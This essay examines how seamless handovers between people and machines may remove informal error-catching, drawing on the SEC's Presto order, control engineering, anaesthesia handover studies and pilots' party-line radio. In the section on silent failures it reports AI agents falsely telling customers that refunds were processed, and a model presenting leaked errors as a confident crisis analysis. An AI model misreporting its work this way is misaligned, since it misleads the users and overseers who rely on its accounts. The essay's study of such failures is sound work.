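# Seamless automation handovers and the loss of informal error-catching

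## What is a seamless handover, and who are the bystanders?

A seamless handover is a transfer of work between people and machines, or between machines, designed so that the people affected do not notice it. In September 2022 the restaurant technology company Presto Automation began installing a voice ordering system of this kind at drive-through restaurants. Software turned a customer's spoken order into text, workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered the order, and software turned the confirmation back into audio for the customer. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order of the US securities regulator that Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, reports that these workers handled every order in the original version and about 70% of orders in a more advanced version piloted from June 2023. In January 2023 Presto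 had told investors that more than 95% of orders needed no intervention, but it was counting only interventions by restaurant staff.

The order changed hands twice within one short exchange, and the customer had no clear sign of it. Usually this is just convenient, but it may have a drawback. People with no duty to check a piece of work sometimes notice that it has gone wrong. For example, a customer queries a bill, a nurse queries a dose, or a pilot hears a controller give another aircraft an instruction that cannot be right. The question is whether seamless handovers remove that safeguard, and how useful it was to begin with.

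### Why designers want handovers to be smooth

Control can pass from a person to a machine, as when a pilot engages an autopilot. It can also pass from a machine to a person, as when a chatbot that cannot answer a customer transfers them to a human worker, which customer-service departments call escalation. Control can also pass between two machines, or between operating modes of the same machine. Designers have good reasons, mostly unrelated to secrecy, to want all these handovers to go smoothly.

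Control engineers have an exact version of this aim, called bumpless transfer. A controller keeps some quantity, such as the temperature of a tank, near a target (the setpoint) by opening and closing a valve. An operator can also set the valve by hand. If the operator's valve setting differs from the controller's when control switches between them, the valve jumps. *Self Balancing Control Stations*, a training text, warns that such a bump can cause large swings in the process and may damage the valve.

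The remedy is to start the new controller from the old one's output. Suppose an operator is holding a valve 40% open. The usual type of controller, called PID, adds together a term for the present error, a term for the error accumulated so far and, often, a term for how fast the error is changing. If the present-error term is 25% and the accumulated term is still zero, switching to automatic would drop the valve from 40% to 25% at once. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes control software that works backwards from the manual value and sets the accumulated term to whatever makes the sum equal it, here 15%. The controller then takes over at 40% and moves the valve gradually from there.

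Other kinds of handover can be seamless too. Brian Hrankowsky, an engineer writing on the automation blog ISA Interchange, reports that nearly everyone in his plants also uses the term for returning control to the operator, with the output staying where it was. For switches between two machines, MathWorks' *Bumpless Control Transfer* describes a waiting controller that tracks the active one's output so that the two match at the switch. Herbst (2019), in *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control*, extends the requirement to changing a controller's settings while it is running.

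A seamless handover protects the equipment by preventing a jolt. It hides nothing from the operator, who has usually thrown the switch. But a jolt is also a sign that something has changed, and a person across the room who watches only the temperature gauge loses that sign. The new controller also starts from the old output, whether or not it was right.

In customer service, the corresponding rule is that users should never have to repeat themselves. *Stop Trying to Delight Your Customers* (Dixon, Freeman and Toman, 2010) drew on a study of more than 75,000 people who had dealt with call centres or self-service channels. Of these, 56% reported having to re-explain an issue and 59% reported being transferred. The paper concluded that sparing customers effort does more for loyalty than exceeding their expectations. The study measured what customers said they intended to do, such as buying again,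 so it doesn't show whether re-explaining ever brought an error to light. One of the paper's examples, the South African bank Nedbank, met the rule by removing the handover altogether, promising that whoever picked up the phone would own the customer's issue from start to finish.

Firms that cannot eliminate a handover pass the record along with it. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, a guide for developers, describes a support service in which one AI agent (a language-model program that can take actions) transfers a customer to another that specialises in refunds. By default, the receiving agent gets the entire conversation. Microsoft's documentation for Copilot Studio, a chatbot builder, promises transfers to human workers "seamlessly and contextually", also with the full history.

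A transfer can be smooth without being hidden, however. Microsoft's instructions include a message telling the customer that a transfer is about to happen. Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, says that the user should never have to repeat anything and that the system should tell the user that a handover is taking place and why. Developers can also instruct their agents never to mention the transfer. The customer is spared the same amount of repetition either way, but if the transfer is hidden, she isn't told that someone or something else is now answering.

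Both traditions reflect a more general ideal of computing. In *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), the computer scientist Mark Weiser wrote that the most profound technologies are "those that disappear" into everyday life. *Undoing Seamlessness* (2022) cites a summary of seamless design as emphasizing clarity, simplicity, ease of use and consistency. But Weiser also advocated systems with "beautiful seams", and other researchers developed that phrase into a school of "seamful" design. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024), which belongs to that school, warns that concealing the gaps between how designers imagined an AI system and how people actually use it can lead to uncritical acceptance. *PatchLens* (2026) draws a more moderate view from the same literature, that no system reveals everything, so the designer always chooses which boundaries to open and which to leave closed.

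### Bystanders, traces and silent failures

A bystander is someone who can see or hear part of a process but has no assigned duty to check that part. Examples include a drive-through customer and a kitchen worker who reads the order on a screen to cook it. Whether someone is a bystander depends on their role in the process. A nurse who only passes on a drug order is a bystander to the prescribing, unless hospital rules require her to verify the dose.

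Informal error-catching occurs when bystanders notice and correct errors outside any required check. For example, the kitchen worker might see nine coffees on an order from a car with one person in it and ask whether the order is right. Formal monitoring consists of checks that an organisation has designed, assigned and recorded, whether people or software carry them out. Examples include a second pharmacist who must sign for each prescription and a program that tests a database every night.

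Both depend on traces. A trace is any sign of a handover or fault that a person could perceive, such as a control wheel that moves by itself, an order spoken aloud or a change in the tone of a reply. Software usually leaves a trace when it breaks. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) notes that when an AI agent's call to an outside service goes wrong, the service typically returns an error, times out or sends back garbled data. Sometimes it returns a normal-looking answer that is wrong.

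That is a silent failure, which produces no alarm, message or other obvious trace. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline's AI agent that tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. In simulated customer-service tasks, such false claims of success made up 45% of the agents' failures in the airline setting and 47% in retail. They made up only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. Because only one setting allowed such checks, Advani cannot rule out that something else about the telecom tasks caused the difference.

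People can sometimes notice "silent" failures by reading a system's output. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, recorded 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system of some 40 scheduled jobs. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks, which reported no problem through most of the incidents. A person reading the output found about 70% of the silent failures, often starting from only an impression that a daily digest looked shallow or that a message had not arrived. This is a direct comparison of reading with formal monitoring, but it is biased in favor of reading. Wu collected only failures that the automated checks had missed, so the checks were bound to look bad. The reader was also the system's designer and owner, who set aside half an hour a week for looking, and so knew and cared more about the system than a bystander would.

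### Hiding the handover, hiding the fault, removing the people

People who complain that automation has become invisible may mean several things, and evidence about one is often presented as evidence about another.

Presto's system hid the handover, so customers could not tell that a worker overseas had entered their order. They could still notice a mistake in the confirmation or in the bag.

An automatic system can also hide a fault when everybody knows that the machine is in charge. In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic paper on what automation leaves for human operators to do, Bainbridge (1983) observed that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects. If a tank springs a leak, the controller lets in more water and the level gauge stays steady until the inlet valve can open no further. Autopilots can hide a developing fault in an aircraft in the same way.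 Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Language models can hide faults in another way. In one of Wu's incidents, error messages leaked into the material that a model was supposed to summarise, and the model turned them into a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at the AI platform Hugging Face. The user received the analysis as a routine digest, so the effect of the fault was visible but looked like healthy output.

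Finally, automation can remove the people who informally caught errors. When a company replaces its telephone clerks with a web form, no clerk is left to say that an address sounds wrong, even if the company announces the change on every page and the form reports its errors clearly.

A real automation project tends to do all of these in the same month, and it also changes what the remaining staff practise and trust. If fewer errors come to light afterwards, a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the handover's invisibility was responsible. The distinction also affects which remedies work. A label reading "you are now talking to a machine" reveals a handover, but it does not expose a masked leak or bring back a dismissed clerk.

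### What a catch depends on

A bystander catches an error through a series of steps, any of which can fail. The error has to leave a trace, and the bystander has to look at it, recognise what it means and speak up. Someone able to act then has to heed the warning.

Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments, argued that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Watching also does not guarantee that a person will recognise an error, since operators required to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what the numbers are. Recognising an error requires some idea of the correct value, which people gradually lose when they no longer do the work.

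Speaking up may achieve nothing either. According to the SEC, a Presto executive objected in January 2023 that the company was advertising its AI's accuracy to investors while humans processed all the orders, and several other senior executives raised similar concerns. Presto did not explain its reliance on human workers in its filings until October 2023, after it had learned of the investigation. These were insiders objecting to a statement to investors, but bystanders with less standing are unlikely to be taken more seriously. AI agents can also fail to act on warnings. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, agents warned about a suspect result often mentioned the warning and reported lower confidence, but still gave the wrong number. A short instruction allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from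 70.1% to 18.2%.

Some invented numbers show how the links combine. Suppose that a fault leaves a trace, and that each bystander looks with probability 0.8, recognises the problem with probability 0.5, speaks up with probability 0.7 and is listened to with probability 0.7. The product is about 0.2, so one bystander catches roughly one visible fault in five. Three bystanders who act independently all miss it with probability 0.8³, or 0.512, so together they catch about 49% of visible faults, which is a useful safeguard even though each of them is unreliable alone.

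Now suppose that only one fault in ten leaves any trace. The same three people catch a tenth of 49%, about 5% of all faults. In general, if a share *t* of faults leaves a trace and each of *n* independent bystanders catches a visible fault with probability *q*, the share of all faults caught is

*t* × (1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ).

With *q* at 0.2 this gives:

| Faults that leave a trace | One bystander | Three | Ten | Upper limit |
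| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 20% | 49% | 89% | 100% |
| One in five | 4% | 10% | 18% | 20% |
| One in ten | 2% | 5% | 9% | 10% |

Onlookers can catch only the faults that leave a visible trace. If one fault in ten does, going from three onlookers to ten raises the share of faults caught only from 5% to 9%, and no number of onlookers could raise it above 10%. Doubling the share of visible faults helps slightly more than adding those seven people.

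Assuming independence probably overstates how many faults the onlookers catch, because people who rely on the same screen tend to miss the same faults, and each may be waiting for another to speak. If the three onlookers always noticed or missed things together, they would catch 20% of visible faults, the same as one onlooker alone, instead of 49%, though the ceiling would not change.

Hiding a fault lowers *t*. Removing people lowers *n*, and when every fault is visible, going from three bystanders to one cuts the share of faults caught from 49% to 20%. The effect of hiding a handover is less certain, because the fault may be just as visible as before. Someone who does not know that a machine has taken over has less reason to look, and may not know which mistakes to expect from it. If that halved each bystander's chance of catching a visible fault from 0.2 to 0.1, three bystanders would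 catch 27%. But hiding the handover could also increase the share caught, since people who know that a machine is doing the work, and who trust it, may look less carefully than they would at a colleague's work.

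## Do handovers that people notice catch errors or cause them?

A seamless handover replaces one that people would have noticed, so any harm it does depends on what noticeable handovers do. Some of the best evidence comes from anaesthesia, where a long operation can outlast an anaesthetist's shift. The departing anaesthetist briefs a replacement, nearly always face to face, and leaves. The replacement is now responsible for the patient, so she is not quite a bystander. But many hospitals have no rule requiring her to check her predecessor's work, so if she finds a mistake in it, that is very close to informal error-catching.

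### Errors that anaesthetists remembered

In the 1970s Jeffrey Cooper, a researcher on anaesthetic safety, and his colleagues began asking anaesthetists to describe preventable errors and equipment failures. Their first 47 interviews, at one teaching hospital, produced 359 incidents, 82% of which involved human error, such as a mixed-up syringe. *An analysis of major errors and equipment failures in anesthesia management* (Cooper, Newbower and Kitz, 1984) collected more than 1,000 incidents from 139 anaesthetists and nurse-anaesthetists.

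In 1982 the group published a paper on incidents in which one anaesthetist had relieved another. Looking back on it in *Tacit Handover, Overt Mishap*, Cooper and Kamdar (2010) recall that relief both caused and caught errors. Poor handovers led to wrong drugs or doses, low blood volume, and a switch to a technique that was unsafe for the patient. But the relieving anaesthetist sometimes identified a problem that the first had not recognised.

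Whether handovers caught more errors than they caused seems to have varied between hospitals. In early results from the second hospital the group studied, changes of anaesthetist had caused as many incidents as they had discovered or corrected, a striking difference from the first hospital. The researchers suspected that the two hospitals handed over cases differently, and concluded that relief might be good practice if the anaesthetists transferred information and authority carefully.

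Interviews of this kind can only compare the incidents that people remember. They give no rate per handover, because nobody counts the handovers at which nothing happened. They may also overstate how often handovers catch errors compared with how often they cause them. When a newcomer finds an error, everyone present knows who found it and when, but an error that began because someone forgot to mention something at the briefing may never be traced back to it.

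Cooper and Kamdar also describe a smooth handover that left out the plan for the patient. A 61-year-old man had a thin catheter in his lower spine, draining fluid after surgery on his aorta. It stuck when an anaesthetist tried to remove it. On a neurosurgeon's advice, the team planned to try again the next day under general anaesthesia, and both doctors wrote this in the chart. The five anaesthetists on duty the next morning all discussed the plan, but the case was delayed until the end of the day. The night anaesthetist, who had arrived by then knowing nothing about it, offered to "take care of the spinal drain case". The head anaesthetist knew she had experience with such drains and simply said yes. She pulled on the catheter while the patient was awake. It broke, and the neurosurgeon had to operate to remove the piece left in the spinal canal.

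The written record was complete, but she did not read it. The theatre schedule also offered a clue, because it listed the drain removal, and doctors do not normally remove these drains in an operating theatre. Cooper and Kamdar suggest that asking why can be hard because the question may look ignorant. If a conversation had been required, she would not have had to decide whether to ask.

### A large study and a trial that disagree

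Researchers have compared patients with and without a handover to find out whether handovers help or harm on balance. Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes*, reviewed 14 such studies. The largest followed 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario, Canada, between 2009 and 2015. Ontario pays replacement anaesthetists under a separate billing code, so the researchers could identify 5,941 operations (1.9%) in which one anaesthetist had taken over completely from another. Within 30 days, 44% of those patients had died, been readmitted to hospital or had a major complication, compared with 29% of the others.

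The two groups differed from the start. Operations with a handover lasted 321 minutes on average, against 199 minutes for the rest, and 42% of them were urgent, against 27%. To adjust for this, the researchers estimated each patient's chance of a handover from age, illnesses, type and length of surgery and other recorded facts. They then gave more weight to patients who had a handover when it was unlikely, or had none when one was likely. Someone who had a handover despite a 2% chance of one would count as 50 people. Weighting cut the gap from 14 percentage points to 6.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 9.1. If handovers caused the remaining difference, they would harm about one patient in 15.

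The trial, reported in *Effect of intraoperative handovers of anesthesia care on mortality, readmission, or postoperative complications among adults* (Meersch, Weiss and colleagues, 2022), was much smaller. It randomly assigned 1,817 patients at 12 German centres to have either a complete change of anaesthetist during the operation or no change. Nearly all the patients had severe systemic disease, and doctors expected every operation to last at least two hours. The first handover typically came 144 minutes into the anaesthetic. The combined outcome was again death, readmission or serious complications within 30 days. It occurred in 268 of 891 patients with a handover (30%) and 284 of 881 without one (33%). Nineteen patients died in the handover group and 30 in the other. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the rate of serious complications was 22% in both groups.

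The trial's result differs from the Ontario estimate by more than the trial's small size can explain. The trial's 95% confidence interval runs from 6.8 points fewer bad outcomes with a handover to 1.9 points more, and the Ontario range starts higher, at 4.5 points more.

Confounding is the most likely explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 of 1,000 operations are routine and 200 are difficult. Complications follow 20% of the routine operations and 50% of the difficult ones, and handovers have no effect. Difficult operations take longer, so 30% of them involve a handover, compared with 5% of the routine ones. The handover group then contains 60 difficult cases and 40 routine ones, and 38% of its patients have complications, compared with about 25% of patients in the group without handovers. That gap is almost as wide as the one in the raw Ontario data, and it arises entirely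 because difficult operations are more likely to involve a handover.

Weighting for difficulty removes this problem only if the records show how difficult the operation was. Trouble during surgery can also cause the handover. If a patient bleeds heavily, the operation can run past the end of the shift, and the new anaesthetist takes over a patient who was already in danger. The billing records would look much the same for a patient whose surgeon had planned an equally long procedure. *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality Among Adults*, a Canadian study of heart surgery, linked handovers to prolonged emergency operations on unstable patients and to inexperienced surgeons. Random assignment avoids the problem because difficult operations are equally likely to fall into either group.

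The other observational studies also suggest that much of the apparent harm comes from differences between the cases. *Intraoperative Transitions of Anesthesia Care* examined 135,810 patients at the Cleveland Clinic in the United States. Death or a major complication followed 8.8% of operations with no handover and 21.2% of those with four or more, nearly triple the raw odds. After adjustment for length, starting time, diagnosis and other factors, each handover was associated with an 8% rise in the odds, or about 36% for four. *Anesthesia Care Handovers and Risk of Adverse Outcomes* found no association in 140,754 anaesthetics. The adjusted odds were about 4% lower per handover, with a confidence interval that included no effect.

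Zou and colleagues nevertheless report a pooled risk of death or complications 44% higher with a handover, which seems too high. In their own table, six of the eight pooled studies have estimates between 11% lower and 9% higher, so an average of the adjusted results should be much closer to zero. The pooled figure probably includes differences between patients that the original studies had adjusted for. Results also varied enormously between studies, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their review cannot establish causation.

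The German result may not hold everywhere. In a talk summarised by Rethinking Clinical Trials, a seminar series on trial methods, Meersch explained that in Germany each operating theatre has its own anaesthetist, and a supervising anaesthetist oversees three or four theatres. When the anaesthetist in the room changed, the supervisor may still have known the patient. In Ontario one physician typically looks after one patient, so more knowledge may be lost when that physician goes home. The trial also excluded nights and weekends, when staff are more tired. None of the centres had a standard protocol, but the researchers told staff what information to pass on, which could have made these briefings better than usual.

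### What a zero can hide

The trial gives good reason to doubt that an ordinary daytime handover does much harm. It does not show how often newcomers catch errors, because it recorded patients' outcomes but not the mistakes behind them.

Suppose that 6% of operations contain an unnoticed error and that a newcomer spots a quarter of these, which is 1.5% of all operations. If an important omission from the briefing causes a new error of similar seriousness in another 1.5%, the handover has no net effect. The net effect would also be zero in a hospital where newcomers neither catch nor cause errors, but abolishing noticeable handovers would remove a safeguard and a hazard only in the first hospital. Cooper's interviews make the first case more plausible, because people reported both kinds of event, but the percentages can't be determined from them.

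Short breaks may allow handovers to catch errors without causing them. During a break, someone new watches the patient for perhaps 15 to 30 minutes before the anaesthetist who knows the case returns. Zou and colleagues report that, in the data on 140,754 anaesthetics, breaks were associated with about 7% lower odds of death or serious complications. The new person noticing errors could explain that result, and so could the original anaesthetist returning rested. But anaesthetists may also prefer to take breaks when the patient is stable, which would make breaks look beneficial even if they had no effect.

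### How a newcomer finds a mistake

Emergency departments change shifts while many patients are still undiagnosed, which makes it easier to see how a handover might reveal an error. *A Conceptual Framework for Studying the Safety of Transitions in Emergency Care*, by Behara, Wears and colleagues, draws on observations of shift changes in five departments in the United States and Canada, with conversations recorded in four of them. The researchers also investigated selected incidents in which a handover had contributed to a failure or to a recovery from one. The paper describes how people behave but gives no rates of failure or recovery.

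In all five departments the handover was a conversation. The person arriving usually opened and closed the discussion of each patient, asked for clarification, and pointed out omissions and contradictions. Besides facts about the patient, the doctors discussed what they expected to happen next, what to do if it did not, and what was still uncertain.

Such a conversation could be useful for at least two reasons. A doctor who diagnosed a patient six hours ago has probably interpreted each new result in light of that diagnosis. The newcomer has not committed herself to it, and may ask about a result that does not fit. The departing doctor also has to explain why a patient seems fine, and may notice a gap in the reasoning before the newcomer says anything. The head of the emergency department at George Washington University Hospital called shift change "an opportunity rather than a risk". *Change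 of shift high risk for ED patients* reports that the incoming physician there generally asks the outgoing one to explain any abnormal laboratory results, list the tests still outstanding, and say what the plan would be depending on what they show.

None of these studies separates the effect of a new person from the effect of the spoken explanation, and both can fail. A newcomer who hears a confident diagnosis may adopt it. The staff whom Behara and colleagues observed described a case that needed little more attention as "all wrapped up and tied with a bow". Such a label saves time, but when it is wrong it probably discourages questions that would expose the mistake. Two emergency doctors also have much of the same training, and Behara and colleagues thought that people in the same job were more likely to share a misunderstanding of a case.

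Sometimes the incoming doctor rejected the label because it did not match the picture she was forming of the patient. She then tried briefly to agree on a better one with the departing doctor. If that failed, she treated the patient much like a new arrival nobody had assessed. This is the most complete form of a fresh look, but it requires her to start the work over.

The setting affected what people could notice. Some departments held their handovers in a separate room, away from the noise and interruptions of the ward, but the arriving staff could not see the patients being discussed. Doctors and nurses almost always held separate handovers, so a nurse who had spent the evening with a patient seldom heard the doctors' account and could not correct it. Staff only sometimes listened in on other people's handovers. Behara and colleagues list this practice, which they call cross-monitoring,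 among the more promising improvements, along with read-back, in which the listener repeats what she has heard.

### When one side is a machine

All of these handovers were noticeable. The German trial compared handovers with no handover, and everyone who took over a patient knew it. It therefore cannot show what would happen if a hospital kept the handover but concealed it, as a seamless system does. The spinal drain case is closer, but it is a single case chosen because it went wrong.

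Handovers between machines also differ from those between anaesthetists. Hospitals replace anaesthetists partly because people get tired, and some of the benefit of relief may come from rest. A machine does not need rest, so a handover between two machines cannot bring that benefit. But a machine can pass on every word of a record, which should reduce the loss of information that makes human handovers dangerous. The night anaesthetist also had access to a full record, but a program can at least be made to process all of it.

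A handover to a machine may not prompt the questions that a person taking over might ask. In a bumpless transfer, the controller starts from the old output by design. An AI agent that receives another agent's whole conversation also receives any mistaken conclusion in it, and nothing in particular prompts it to challenge that conclusion unless a developer has told it to check. Neither handover requires anyone to explain the work so far to a person who might find the explanation odd.

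A person who takes over from a machine could still look at the work afresh, but the hospital evidence comes from newcomers who did the same job every day. They knew what a normal blood result looked like and could question the person who had ordered it. Someone who rarely does the task by hand may know too little to be suspicious, and an automatic system may give her no explanation to question. A noticeable handover would show her when to check, but she would have little basis for judging what she saw.

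## What do pilots lose when they stop overhearing each other?

Pilots on a shared radio frequency hear a controller's instructions to other aircraft, and because they receive the same kind of instruction every day, they may know when one is wrong. But aviation authorities are moving some of these instructions to data link, which sends each message as text to a single aircraft. The crew that receives the message hears a chime, but the crews around it hear nothing, so for them the handover from a controller's voice to a machine is seamless.

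### What a shared frequency carries

All aircraft under one controller tune to the same frequency, so each crew can hear what the controller says to the others. The information pilots pick up this way is called party-line information. They hear, for example, that the aircraft ahead has met turbulence or that others are waiting an hour to land. A controller's tone can reveal that something is urgent, and hearing chatter reassures pilots that the radio works.

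In *Identification of Important "Party Line" Information Elements*, Midkiff and Hansman (1992) analysed recordings of flights arriving at Chicago. About 90% of transmissions contained information that another crew could in principle have used. This is an upper limit, because they counted even trivial information, and only a small part of it normally matters to any one aircraft.

Voice radio also causes errors. Two people who speak at once block each other, and a controller in a hurry may give more numbers than a pilot can remember. Pilots therefore read each instruction back, and the controller is supposed to correct any mistake. *Evaluation of Mixed-Mode Data-Link Communications* (Prinzel, Shelton and colleagues) cites earlier findings that controllers corrected 89% of read-back errors from aircraft in cruise but only 50% on the frequency for aircraft taxiing. This formal check therefore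 appears to be weakest at the airport, where a second listener might be most useful. Data link avoids some of these errors because the crew can reread the text or load it into the flight computer.

### Important but unreliable, according to pilots

Midkiff, an airline pilot, left questionnaires in the mailboxes of 1,500 American Airlines crew members based in Chicago. Only 184 came back, probably from people with stronger views than most. Respondents rated each kind of party-line information from 1 to 5 for importance, accuracy and availability.

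Reports of windshear, a sudden change in wind that can cost a landing aircraft much of its airspeed, received the highest importance rating. Reports of an aircraft on the crew's landing runway and of an aircraft crossing the runway in use came next. An accident at Los Angeles involving an aircraft on a landing runway happened during the survey and may have raised the rating for reports of that hazard.

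Information about controllers' errors scored 3.9 for importance but only 3.1 for accuracy, the lowest of any group, and it also scored lowest for availability. *'Party Line' Information Use Studies and Implications for ATC Datalink Communications* (Hansman, Pritchett and Midkiff, 1995) describes a later survey of private, commuter, major-airline and military pilots that had a similar result. Most of them considered this information critical on the ground and near the airport, but they again gave it disproportionately low marks for accuracy and availability. Pilots seem to want to catch controllers' mistakes by listening, but they don't seem confident that they can.

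### Nine events in a simulator

Midkiff and Hansman then tested what crews did with the information. Seven two-pilot airline crews flew three legs between Californian airports in a full-motion simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The researchers scripted nine events into the background radio traffic, using kinds of information that pilots had rated as important. An experienced pilot scored the crews' responses from video, cockpit conversation and flight data, and a second pilot spot-checked the scores.

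A crew counted as acting if it changed an aircraft setting, altered the flight path or queried the controller. Three events have scores for only six crews, because one crew lost a leg to technical trouble and a controller once departed from the script.

| What the crew could overhear | Unaware | Aware, did not act | Acted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windshear reports from aircraft landing ahead | 0 | 0 | 6 |
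| Long delays given to others waiting to land | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Turbulence reported ahead | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Another aircraft not acknowledging an order to stop at a taxiway crossing | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| An aircraft slow to leave the landing runway | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| A crossing aircraft unable to see them as they climbed | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| The controller turning the aircraft behind them but not their own | 1 | 5 | 0 |
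| A light aircraft heading for their holding pattern | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| An aircraft cleared across their runway during take-off | 6 | 0 | 0 |

All six scored crews acted on the windshear reports, mostly by adjusting their approach speed and discussing how they would escape. After hearing the delays given to others, most crews decided at once to divert. Crews acted on 17 of 20 occasions across the three events about weather and delays, but on 2 of 40 across the six events about other traffic.

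Two of the traffic events contained a plain mistake by the controller, and no crew caught either. In one, which six crews faced, the controller cleared another aircraft to cross the runway just after the crew had begun its take-off in poor visibility. In the other, the controller turned the aircraft behind the crew towards the airport but forgot to turn the crew. The table counts five crews as aware of this second event, but they knew only that they were in a queue of arrivals.

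The event with an aircraft on the landing runway is different, because all seven crews understood the danger. They discussed and prepared for a go-around (breaking off the approach). Then they waited for the tower to order it, even though they could see the other aircraft once they came out of the cloud. The order came at roughly 300 feet, so they may have had only moments to decide for themselves.

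The results may understate how much crews notice on an ordinary flight. The crews in the study had half a day to learn a cockpit with an unfamiliar control stick and touch screens, which probably left them less attention for the radio. Seven crews are also too few to give reliable percentages. But the difference between weather and traffic was large and appeared within the same crews.

### Why the crews kept quiet

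Midkiff and Hansman attribute part of the contrast to workload. Of the two events noticed least, one came while crews were setting take-off power and the other while they were working out whether they had enough fuel to keep waiting. The turbulence and windshear reports came when crews had time to listen and plan.

Deference also seems to matter. Controllers are normally responsible for separating aircraft, and pilots often receive instructions that look odd from one cockpit but make sense on the controller's screen. They therefore tend to assume the controller has the whole picture, and hesitate to point out a possible mistake. This is an inference, drawn mainly from how crews behaved, so it is less certain than the counts.

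Acting on a misunderstanding can also be dangerous. An unnecessary request for a detour around turbulence does little harm because the controller has to approve it, but a crew that turns to avoid traffic it has misunderstood could create the conflict it feared. The simulator also lacked TCAS, a cockpit system that displays nearby aircraft and warns of collisions. Hansman and colleagues suggest that without it the crews could not confirm what they thought they had heard.

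The party line often failed at different points between trace and response. Busy crews did not take in the trace, while less busy ones recognised a problem but did not speak. A crew waiting for the tower to order a go-around may have been behaving reasonably, because the controller was already talking to the aircraft on the runway and so knew it was there.

### Taking the voices away

The simulator study also included flights with data link, on which crews could not overhear the aircraft that was slow to leave the runway. Over six approaches, crews took an average of 6.0 seconds with voice and 8.3 seconds with data link to stop descending after the order to go around. Their aircraft lost an average of 48 feet with voice and 69 feet with data link.

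The study does not show that overhearing saved 2.3 seconds. The clock started when the controller began to speak or when the data-link chime sounded, so the data-link times included reading the message. A voice can also sound urgent. The crews with voice had overheard the problem and prepared for it, but the study had no condition that separated the effect of overhearing from those of reading time and vocal urgency. Individual times ranged from 4 to 9 seconds by voice and from 5 to 11 by data link, so even the difference might be due to chance.

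Prinzel and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of overhearing. Twelve crews flew approaches and taxied in poor visibility at a simulated Chicago O'Hare, using four versions of the communication system. One delivered every clearance by both voice and text. Another sent clearances as text but required pilots to read them back aloud on the shared frequency. A third used text alone, and the fourth added a display to the text, showing where other aircraft intended to go. Each crew met four unexpected errors, so only three crews faced each error under each version.

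The clearest result came from a message sent to the wrong aircraft. Shortly before landing, each crew received taxi instructions that the controller had meant for an aircraft with a similar call sign. All six crews without voice accepted them. None of the six crews with voice did, because they could also hear the clearance spoken with the other aircraft's call sign. Overhearing reliably caught this error, but in this case the crews could compare two versions of the same message.

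In another scenario, an aircraft had stopped on the landing runway and the controller had not noticed. Crews with voice heard it, began discussing it early, and had ample time to go around. Of the three crews with text alone, one landed with the aircraft still on the runway, and the other two went around only because their captains saw it on an infrared display. Crews with the display of other aircraft's intentions also avoided it, but were slow to understand the situation and reported a heavy workload.

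These crews were more willing to act than those at Ames, possibly because nobody else was dealing with the aircraft on the runway. The infrared display may also have given them confirmation that the Ames crews lacked. Either way, pilots who overhear an error can sometimes correct it, and the low counts from Ames don't show how pilots always behave.

### When overhearing causes the error

A pilot can also act on an instruction meant for someone else. In *Flight Deck Party Line/Situational Awareness*, Neumeier, Mitman and colleagues (1994) searched the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US collection of incident reports, for errors connected with the party line. Some pilots had received inaccurate information, and others had responded wrongly to what they heard. In almost half of the wrong responses, a crew followed another aircraft's clearance because the call signs were similar.

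The reports do not give a rate, and they cannot be compared with the errors that overhearing caught, because the researchers looked only for harm. Data link should still prevent many of these mix-ups, since the other crew never receives the message. But the misdirected taxi instructions at the simulated O'Hare show that a controller can make a similar mistake by addressing the text to the wrong aircraft, and then no other crew can object.

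### San Francisco, July 2017

Just before midnight on 7 July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus A320 approached San Francisco with clearance to land on runway 28R. The parallel runway, 28L, was closed and its lights were off. According to KQED, the crew mistook the lights of 28R for those of 28L, so they lined up with the taxiway to the right of 28R. Four airliners were standing on it. The Airbus passed over the first two and came within about 60 feet of the ground before it climbed, according to US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) findings reported in Flight Safety Foundation's *Crew Lack of Awareness Cited in SFO Taxiway Overflight Incident*.

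As the Airbus came in, a pilot on the ground asked over the radio where it was going and said it was on the taxiway. The controller then ordered a go-around. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, credited the controller in a statement quoted by Calfas (2017). But the Air Canada captain told investigators he broke off the approach because "things were not adding up", according to AeroSafety World's *'Something Was Not Right'* (2018). The pilot on the ground noticed the error, but his call may not have been what saved the aircraft.

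He had not overheard a mistake either, because the clearance to land on 28R was correct. He saw an airliner's lights coming straight at a row of parked aircraft, and the shared frequency let him warn everyone at once. Data link need not remove that ability if pilots keep a voice channel open and keep listening to it. He also had more reason to speak than the crews at Ames did, because he could see the mistake and see that nobody was correcting it.

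### Austin, February 2023

Overhearing played a more direct part in the incident at Austin on 4 February 2023. In dense fog before dawn, a Southwest Boeing 737 reported that it was ready to depart. NTSB's *Runway Incursion and Overflight* (2024) explains that the controller could not see the aircraft and had no equipment to track it on the ground. He assumed it was waiting at the edge of the runway, but it was still 550 feet short of the line where aircraft hold. He cleared it for take-off and told its crew that a FedEx Boeing 767 was three miles out.

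The FedEx crew heard this and worried about where the Southwest aircraft was. They asked the controller to confirm that they could land. He reassured them that they could, and added that a 737 would depart before they arrived. The crew had noticed a possible conflict and questioned it, which the crews in the simulator seldom did.

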